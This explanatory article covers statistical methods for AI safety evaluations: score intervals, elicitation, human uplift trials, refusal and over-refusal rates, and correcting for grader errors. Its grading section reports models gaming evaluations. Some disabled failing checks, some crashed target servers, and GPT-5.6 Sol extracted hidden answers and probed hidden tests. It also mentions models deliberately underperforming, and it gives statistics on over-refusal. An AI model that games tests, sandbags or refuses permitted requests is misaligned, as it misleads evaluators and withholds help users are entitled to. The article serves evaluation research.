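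The study applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. This extra precision is only as trustworthy as the additional assumptions behind it, some of which the method provides ways to check.

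On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A developer should therefore be careful about arguing that a test is demanding because experts say it is.

The method also distinguishes between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the models in one comparison averaged about 83%. One task consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but their results on each question were fairly consistent across runs. On the arguments, results for the same question varied more, and the questions differed less from one another. Extra runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the argument score more than in the table score.

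### Small tests

The bell curve is a poor approximation for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained it. The interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

The problem is most obvious when a model gets everything right. With 20 right answers out of 20, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions can't prove that the model never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, includes every true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the result. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

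Scores at the bottom of the scale have the same problem, which is more worrying for safety. If a model fails all 20 tasks on a test of a dangerous skill, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. The developer has shown only that the model is not good at these tasks, not that it can't do them. Tests of dangerous skills are often small because experts have to write and check the questions. For example, the private set of biological weapons questions in Anthropic's Claude 4 report had only 33. The evalstats package does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

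If the questions were independent, the Wilson interval for Model M would be 55.1% to 68.4%, almost the same as the simple interval. With 200 questions, the choice of formula matters far less than whether the developer accounts for the groups. But Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. With only 50 groups, the interval of 52.0% to 72.0% may therefore be slightly too narrow.

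In their simulations of small grouped tests, only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups produced intervals of the right width. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the test, and update it with the results. The resulting 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior and the rest of the statistical model are right.

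The AI Security Institute has built a set of Bayesian tools for evaluations, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). They are designed for results that come in layers, with several runs of each question, several questions on each topic, several topics in each field, and usually several models. Analysing each topic separately leaves very little data for each estimate, while combining all the data hides the differences between topics. HiBayES uses a compromise called partial pooling, in which the results for each topic also inform the estimates for the others.

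Suppose Model M gets all four questions right in one group. Its score for that procedure is 100%, but four questions are too few to justify much confidence in that score. In a simple statistical model with an overall average of 62% and a within-group correlation of 0.4, the pooled estimate for that procedure is about 90%. If Model M gets all four questions wrong in another group, the estimate for that group is about 17%. With more questions in a group, the estimate would stay closer to the group's own score.

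Luettgau and colleagues argue that this method gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, while they suggest at least 20 to 30 results per group for conventional methods such as t-tests. This is useful for long tasks that may cost hundreds of dollars to run once. The drawbacks are that evaluators have to choose a prior, which can noticeably affect the result when data are scarce, and need more skill to check that the analysis has worked. A report that uses such a method should state the prior and ideally also show the results under a different one.

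They also give an example of why uncertainty matters for safety. Suppose a developer would be concerned about a model that scores above 25% on some test. Treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous makes no sense when the uncertainty is several points either way.

### Getting the model's best performance

All these intervals describe Model M's accuracy with the particular prompts, tools and computing budget that its developer used. If a better prompt would have raised the score to 75%, the model was capable of 75% all along. A capability score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do. The top of Model M's interval, 72.0%, is a plausible upper limit on its accuracy only under this set-up, and a determined user with a better set-up might get a higher score.

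A score can overstate a model's capability. The model may guess correctly on a multiple-choice test or remember questions from its training data. The evaluators may also adjust their prompts until they suit one set of questions, which makes the score higher than the model would get on other questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, the July guide from the network of government institutes, calls this last mistake one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the questions into three separate sets:

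- **An exploratory set** of perhaps two to five questions, for getting a feel for how the model behaves.
- **A tuning set**, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings.
- **An evaluation set**, typically 20% to 30%, which the evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning.

Following this advice can make the final score less precise. If Model M's developer had to take its tuning questions out of the 200, it might have 60 left, or 15 groups of four. At the same score and correlation, the margin of error would grow from 10 to about 18 points. But the guide says that the percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of tuning questions is what matters, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can keep more of it for the final test.

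Evaluators can try many settings. Higher reasoning effort, which makes a model work through a problem for longer before it answers, generally improves performance, especially in fields such as advanced mathematics, but costs more. Results can also depend on which company runs the model, because some providers compress models to save money or misconfigure them. The guide therefore suggests checking early results against published scores.

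Elicitation also complicates comparisons between models, because the same prompt may suit one model much better than another. According to the guide, the graders and marking rules should always be the same, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do. Reports should then state how much effort went into elicitation for each model, because a developer will know its own model best.

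### Grading and cheating

When the grader is a language model, the network's guide recommends checking it against human marks on a representative sample of answers. Evaluators can then use the sample to correct the score through prediction-powered inference. If the model grader scores the sample 5 points too high, they subtract about 5 points from the overall score and widen the interval to reflect uncertainty about the correction. The evalstats package requires at least 15 human marks for this.

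A harder problem is that a model can get the right result in the wrong way. This is especially common on agent tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task on a computer. NIST explains that a model that can write and run code can complete a task in many ways that the task's designers never intended.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found two kinds of cheating in its own records. In what NIST calls solution contamination, the model gets the answer, for example by finding a walkthrough of a hacking challenge online. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. Some models asked to fix a program disabled the checks that would have shown it was still broken, and some asked to break into a server crashed it instead. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI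 used language models to search the transcripts for known forms of cheating, because there were too many for people to read.

Evaluators must also decide how to score the cheating they find, and this choice can affect the result more than the statistical analysis does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to measure its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and on others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

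| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of these is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for completing long software projects when it only found a hole in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval goes up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

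If METR had published only its standard result, readers would have seen a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, which contains neither of the other two estimates because it doesn't account for uncertainty about the scoring rule. Any estimate far beyond 16 hours is also mostly extrapolation, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take that long or longer, as The Decoder reported.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

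## Comparisons with a control group or a reference model

Model M's capability score doesn't measure how much the model would help a person, so the developer needs a comparison to fill in the second row of its summary.

The developer of Model M could compare people who have the model with people who don't. If it runs this trial well, it can claim that access to Model M caused a change in what these people could do, and estimate roughly how large the change was. Or it could give Model M and a reference model the same tasks and compare their scores. This is much cheaper, but it supports only a claim about the models, such as that Model M does no better than one already on the market. To conclude that releasing Model M adds little risk, the developer also has to assume that the reference model was safe enough.

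Developers have rarely reported trials with people. In an earlier count by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of AI help for novices in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers believe it is the largest trial of its kind.

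Researchers can't recruit the people the developer is worried about, such as bioterrorists, so they use participants who should resemble them. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All of them took a four-hour course on using language models, because people who have never used a chatbot may get little out of one.

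An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and 76 to use only the internet. Random assignment justifies a claim about cause. If people could choose their group, more motivated people might choose the language models and do better because of their motivation. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, which a confidence interval accounts for.

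Uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Here, the control group had search engines, textbooks, databases, YouTube and read-only access to forums, but the researchers blocked chatbots and search engines' AI summaries. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous content). Four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

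Researchers should choose the main outcome before a trial starts, or they may pick whichever result looks best. In one trial, participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies, and some pointed out that expectations about AI can change how participants perform. But the people who grade the work don't need to know who used a chatbot. In the Boston trial, two couriers collected samples labelled with codes and mixed the two groups' samples before assessment. This helped because the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial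 ended, which would look suspicious if they had known who was in which group.

The main analysis should count all participants in the group they were assigned to, including those who dropped out. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the work. Excluding dropouts means the comparison is no longer random, because the people who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other.

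The choice affected whether the AI group's advantage on the cell-growing task was statistically significant, which by convention means a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of getting a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference.) Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, with a p-value of 0.059. Among regular attenders, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025.

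### Model M's trial

The developer of Model M recruits 120 people with basic scientific training and randomly assigns 60 to use Model M and 60 to use only the internet. All attempt the same simulated task. With Model M, 15 of the 60 succeed (25%), compared with 9 of the 60 in the control group (15%).

The difference is 10 percentage points. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the two success rates:

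standard error = √( p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂ )

The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 60), or about 7.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −4 to +24 points. The developer could also report the ratio of the two success rates.

| Way of stating the result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Value if the model made no difference |
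|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +10 points | −4 to +24 points | 0 |
| Ratio | 1.67 | 0.79 to 3.5 | 1 |

These figures describe the same 120 people, but "ten more successes per hundred people" sounds fairly modest, while "67% more likely to succeed" sounds alarming. The contrast is greater when success is rare. A model that raises people's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% adds only 0.2 percentage points, but it triples the number of successful attacks if the number of attempts stays the same. A report should give both success rates so that readers can calculate either the difference or the ratio.

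### Why "not significant" is not "no uplift"

Model M's interval for the difference includes zero, and the p-value is about 0.17. The estimated uplift is 10 points, so an uplift of 20 points fits the data about as well as an uplift of zero. The developer could truthfully write that it found no statistically significant uplift, but many readers would wrongly take this to mean that Model M doesn't help.

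The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its power is the chance that it would produce a significant result if the uplift were real. For 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ) / d²

where d is the true difference, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If the true success rates are 25% and 15%, the developer needs about 250 people per group. With 60 per group, the power is only about 28%, so the trial would miss a real 10-point uplift roughly seven times out of ten.

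*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter standard that would make this worse. It uses a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives would set a bad precedent in a young field. That makes sense for a company's claim that its product makes workers more productive. But Model M's developer would be happy to find no effect, and the dangerous mistake would be to miss a real one. At the 0.005 level, the developer would need about 420 people per group to have the same power. The paper also recommends reporting the size of the effect with its interval and labeling the strength of the evidence instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant, which is more useful here.

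A developer who wants to claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift should use an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, the developer chooses a margin, the largest uplift it would treat as negligible. It passes the test only if the data rule out anything larger, which usually means that the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within the margin. (The usual test also rules out large effects in the other direction, but a developer concerned about misuse only needs the upper end.)

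Model M's 90% interval runs from −2 to +22 points, so it would fail with any margin below about 22. With a margin of 5 points, the trial would need about 630 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing, even if Model M made no difference and 15% of each group succeeded. The developer has to base the margin on how bad a successful attack would be and how many people might try, rather than on statistics.

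Few research teams could run a trial that large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power and hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. According to the paper, regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that depends on one answer.

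The developer of Model M does face such a decision. It could still learn a lot from a small descriptive study about where novices get stuck, provided nobody summarises the study as "no uplift". McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports state what a trial does and doesn't have enough power to show. For Model M, this means reporting the 10-point estimate with its interval and adding that the trial would probably have missed an uplift of that size.

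### What novices did in the laboratory

In the Boston trial, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of about −10 to +7 using a method suited to such small counts.

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large uplift in percentage points. In relative terms, however, the result is compatible with AI either cutting novices' chances to a quarter of what they would otherwise be or more than doubling them.

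Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had also forecast rates that were too high, 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, using the kind of partial pooling that HiBayES uses for test scores. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at 85.5%. This analysis deserves somewhat less weight than the main result because the researchers did not plan it in advance.

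Other results point the same way. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. On the DNA task, though, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, possibly because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

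These results suggest a modest benefit from mid-2025 models, with a lot of uncertainty. They are a poor guide to the current worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as one, because models and people's skill at using them are both improving. Newer models already score well above o3, one of the models in the trial, on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Results were very different in a study of written and computer-based tasks that used models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

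The design was weaker than that of the Boston trial, partly because ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. But the kind of task probably explains most of the gap between the two studies' results. The models alone often did better than novices who were using them, so a participant could do well just by copying a model's answer, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to keep the cells alive. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that mentions "uplift" without describing the task.

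### The trial in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes an uplift trial that tests planning rather than laboratory work. Biologists with PhDs but no background in biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards.

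| Group | Size | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated in the card's text |
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working by itself as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. This shows uplift, but readers can't tell how much the model helped these biologists, because the control group had only six people and the text gives neither their average nor an interval for the difference.

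The comparison between models is also weak. People with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than people with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests that the time allowed may explain some of the differences, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the other two groups had three. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance. Anthropic had published the Opus 4.6 figure of 6.6 in February, so the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups apparently took part at different times, in which case random assignment did not make them comparable.

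Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but they averaged 4.3. That would have met the earlier threshold of 4.5, which Anthropic lowered in the February card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it thought 1.8 better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. This is plausible, since a protocol with four fatal errors will not work until someone fixes them, and Opus 4.6 would have missed either threshold. Still, a reader who saw only the April card would not know that 4.3 would have counted as an important signal a few months earlier.

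### Control groups when everyone has AI

The "internet only" condition is becoming harder to create and less realistic. Search engines display AI answers, websites publish text written by AI, and participants can use a chatbot at home. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug.

When people in the control group secretly use AI, the groups become more alike, and the measured uplift is usually too small. This is a particular concern for safety researchers because the error makes a model look safer. Researchers can reduce the problem by lending out restricted laptops, blocking sites, keeping the groups apart, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people admit to breaking the rules.

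Even with perfect enforcement, the developer has to decide what the control group should represent. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This baseline stays fixed, so it shows how much AI has added in total. A control group with today's free chatbots would show how much one more release adds to what people already have. That figure may be more relevant to whether withholding a particular model would prevent any harm, but it will tend to shrink as other models improve, even if attackers keep becoming more capable.

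Participants can also get better at using AI over time. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete novices to get little uplift at first but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Another complained that people confuse how well users can exploit a model now with how well they could exploit it a few years after its release. A trial before release measures only how well participants can exploit the model at that time.

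### Small steps between models

Reference-model comparisons avoid many of these difficulties. They need no volunteers, and evaluators can repeat them cheaply. Evaluators can also compare the models question by question, which gives a narrower confidence interval for the difference between them. But the reference model is usually the previous release, so the baseline changes with each release.

Suppose 10% of novices can complete some dangerous task with the internet alone, and each new model raises that figure by 4 percentage points. After five models, 30% can do it. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more helpful than the one before, and no realistic trial would contradict that. A trial would need more than 1,000 people per group to detect the first 4-point step with 80% power, but only about 60 per group to detect the total increase from 10% to 30%.

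Something similar has happened with scores on the Virology Capabilities Test:

| Model | Score | Change from the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.397 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.477 | +0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.483 | +0.006 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.574 | +0.091 |

Anthropic accurately described Opus 4.6's score as comparable to Opus 4.5's. But the score rose by almost 18 points over the whole series, and all four models scored well above the human experts' average.

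In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic warned that comparing each model with earlier ones on a set of creative biology questions could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. It therefore did not treat those comparisons as strong evidence that the model was below the company's highest risk level. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues used the same metaphor.

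The cards still contain conclusions of this kind. In a trial on creative biology, Anthropic gave some of 20 biologists with PhDs access to Opus 4.6 and the rest only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, and Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. With groups that small, the comparison could have missed even a fairly large improvement. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and graders judged the results to be consistent with earlier generations of models.

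Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. In June, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Developers could make slow changes easier to see by keeping one old model, or one fixed human baseline, in every report alongside the latest reference model. They would also need to keep the tasks, time limits and grading rules the same. When a test has to change, they could run the old model on the new version, as Anthropic did when it updated its virology test.

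## Refusal rates, and telling refusal from inability

For the third row of its summary, the developer of Model M sends the model 1,000 harmful requests about biology with the safeguards on. A grader flags eight of the answers as harmful. The developer could report that Model M responded safely to 99.2% of the requests, but this figure depends heavily on which requests the developer chose and how accurate the grader was.

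### Choosing the requests

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, with harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Korean. It measured the over-refusal rate on a separate set of harmless requests covering the same areas and languages.

The harmless requests have to touch on sensitive subjects, because almost no model refuses everyday requests such as one for a soup recipe. Older public test sets, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, also used harmless questions that look harmful. Sonnet 5's over-refusals rose most on explosives, where it was sometimes too cautious about safety procedures and regulation.

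Developers can also make the requests harder. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations based on real use, chosen because its existing models did not yet handle them well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A model that scores 90% on a set like this may be safer than one that scores 99% on direct requests for bomb-making instructions.

Model M's developer uses only biology requests because an average over many subjects could hide a poor result on pathogens.

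### Two rates that pull against each other

Anthropic published both rates for the following models in September 2026, first without a system prompt and then with the one from its consumer product, Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
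| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the system prompt, every model gave harmful answers less often and refused needlessly more often. A reader who saw only the harmless response rates would think the system prompt had no downside.

Even a low over-refusal rate can produce many needless refusals, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose users send a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1% are harmful. At Fable 5.1's test rates, the system prompt would prevent about 490 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals. Preventing those answers easily justifies the refusals if the harmful requests are about nerve agents, but may not if they are about cannabis. Real requests will differ from the test sets, so these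 numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

Developers can sometimes improve one rate without making the other worse. OpenAI plots the two rates against each other and reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in this sense, which is more impressive than a higher refusal rate alone.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

Counting only refusals and non-refusals works badly when some responses fall between refusal and full compliance. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests. It refuses 80, answers 12 with safe and useful information, gives some of the requested help on 5, and complies fully with 3. The same responses give a refusal rate of 80% and a harmless response rate of 92% if the grader counts partial help as harmful, or 97% if not.

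Partial help is common in long conversations. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 built a system for profiling people but declined to use it to classify social media posts. In another, Fable 5.1 helped with the messages for a social media campaign but refused to write the posting schedule that would have made the campaign's accounts look like independent people. Whether such help is harmful depends on how much of the work remains for the user. Anthropic's newest test of influence campaigns counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful.

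A model that uses tools can take a harmful action and then write a harmless reply, so OpenAI grades what the model did as well as its final message.

A model may answer a harmless question but add so many warnings that the answer is barely useful. This is a borderline case of over-refusal, and a simple count of refusals would miss it.

### Scores near the ceiling

Recent models have very little room to improve on plain harmful requests. In Anthropic's June results for child safety, Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gave harmless responses 100% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 99.95% of the time. The test therefore can't show which of the first three models is safest.

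Scores were already close to 100% in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% on Anthropic's overall test, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Opus 4.5 then reached 99.78%. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that release, called the test saturated and looked instead at over-refusals, which had risen from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5.

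The 2026 models in the table score lower than this without a system prompt, but that doesn't show that they are less safe, because Anthropic keeps updating its tests. In June, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% (plus or minus 0.14 points) for Fable 5 on Claude.ai. In September, it reported 99.54% (plus or minus 0.07) for the same model. The apparent failure rate had fallen by more than two thirds, and Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of the evaluation. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable within one report than across reports.

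A nearly perfect score on single requests is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in conversations. For its longer tests, Anthropic has experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model then plays that user. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 had a harmless response rate of 98.80% on single requests about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 63% of conversations, plus or minus 10 points. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the figure for conversations rose to 90%. The grading rules differ, so the single-request and conversation figures aren't exactly comparable. But reviewers found that Sonnet 5 often noticed an early sign of distress and then failed to act on it later in the conversation, a weakness that single requests can't reveal.

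### When the grader is wrong

The grader flags 0.8% of Model M's answers as harmful, which would be the true rate if the grader made no mistakes. The developer has people check a sample of its decisions and finds that the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

If a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and it flags eight answers out of 1,000, false alarms distort the count more than missed answers do. Nearly all the answers are harmless, so about five of the eight flags are probably false alarms. That leaves about three harmful answers that the grader caught. Adding the ones it missed, and using unrounded figures, gives an estimated total of about 3.4 harmful answers, or 0.34%.

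The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

true rate = ( flagged rate + specificity − 1 ) / ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 )

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by splitting the flags into correct ones and false alarms:

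flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + ( 1 − specificity ) × ( 1 − true rate )

Solving this for the true rate gives the formula above. For Model M, the result is (0.008 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.34%.

This estimate is quite uncertain. The Wilson interval for 8 flags in 1,000 answers is 0.41% to 1.57%, which becomes zero (the formula gives a slightly negative number) to about 1.2% after correction. Even this range assumes that the developer knows the grader's error rates exactly, and the result is very sensitive to one of them.

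| Share of harmless answers wrongly flagged | Corrected failure rate for Model M |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89% |
| 0.2% | 0.67% |
| 0.5% | 0.34% |
| 0.8% | 0% |

By contrast, if the grader caught 80% of harmful answers instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.34% to 0.38%. When failures are rare, the developer mostly needs to know the false alarm rate, and measuring it takes a lot of human checking. If people checked 200 harmless answers and found one false alarm, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate would run from about 0.1% to 2.8%, which is far too wide to be useful here.

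A grader accurate enough for one task can be useless for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Those rates are fine when similar pairs are reasonably common, but a grader with the same specificity would produce about 32 false alarms in Model M's 1,000 answers, four times the number of flags the developer saw.

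The final interval should account for uncertainty in both the flagged rate and the grader's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating this interval and a way to build the human-checked sample that makes it narrower. The study of reviewers used a bootstrap, repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times with randomly resampled data and error rates and taking the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

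If the grader is little better than guessing, the formula's denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. It also points out that a developer can reuse the grader's error rates for another model only if the grader makes mistakes equally often on both models. This is a strong assumption for refusals. Fable 5.1 sometimes declined a request and then supplied related details, and a grader checked only on models that refuse more bluntly might well misjudge such answers.

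Because the grader flagged only eight answers, the developer of Model M can skip the formula and have experts read all eight to remove the false alarms. The experts would still have to estimate how many harmful answers the grader missed, and they can't do that from the flagged answers alone. They could test the grader on harmful answers from the safeguards-off version, though these may be easier to spot than the rare harmful answers Model M gives with its safeguards on.

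The same issue affects published results. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on Claude.ai, which is a failure rate of 0.47%. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200 could produce all of those failures.

### A refusal hides what the model knows

Refusals can also make a capability score almost meaningless. With safeguards on, Model M refuses 130 of the developer's 200 biology questions and gets 42 of the other 70 right. Its score is 21% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if they are left out.

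Neither figure shows what Model M can do, because its true score depends on how it would have done on the 130 questions it refused. That score could be anywhere from 21%, if it would have failed them all, to 86% (172 out of 200), if it would have answered them all correctly. The 60% is right only if the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the ones it answered, but safeguards don't refuse questions at random. The refused questions are probably the more dangerous ones, and they may be harder than the rest or cover material on which the model does especially well.

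More questions of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because it doesn't come from chance. To narrow it, the developer has to run the test with safeguards off. Model M scores 62% in that run, so the 60% figure was close, but nobody could have known that in advance.

Sonnet 5's results on a hacking test show the same problem. Anthropic gave the model crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into a working attack. With safeguards off, Sonnet 5 never produced a complete attack, but it got partway in 33 of 250 attempts. Claude Mythos 5, also with safeguards off, produced a complete attack in 88.4% of attempts. With safeguards on, Sonnet 5 scored zero. A reader who saw only that zero couldn't have told whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguards had stopped it.

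The safeguards-off result can still be too low, because helpful-only models sometimes refuse or lose some ability in training. For its biology tests of Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran several versions, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate a model's maximum ability, but it wouldn't help if every version underperformed on purpose.

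### The case for publishing both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test dangerous capabilities with safeguards off and refusals with safeguards on, and report both. Attackers may get past the safeguards, remove them with further training, or steal the model, so the safeguards-off result approximates the worst case. The safeguards-on result shows what people can get from the model as the developer offers it. The two results together suggest what to do:

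| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often helps with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
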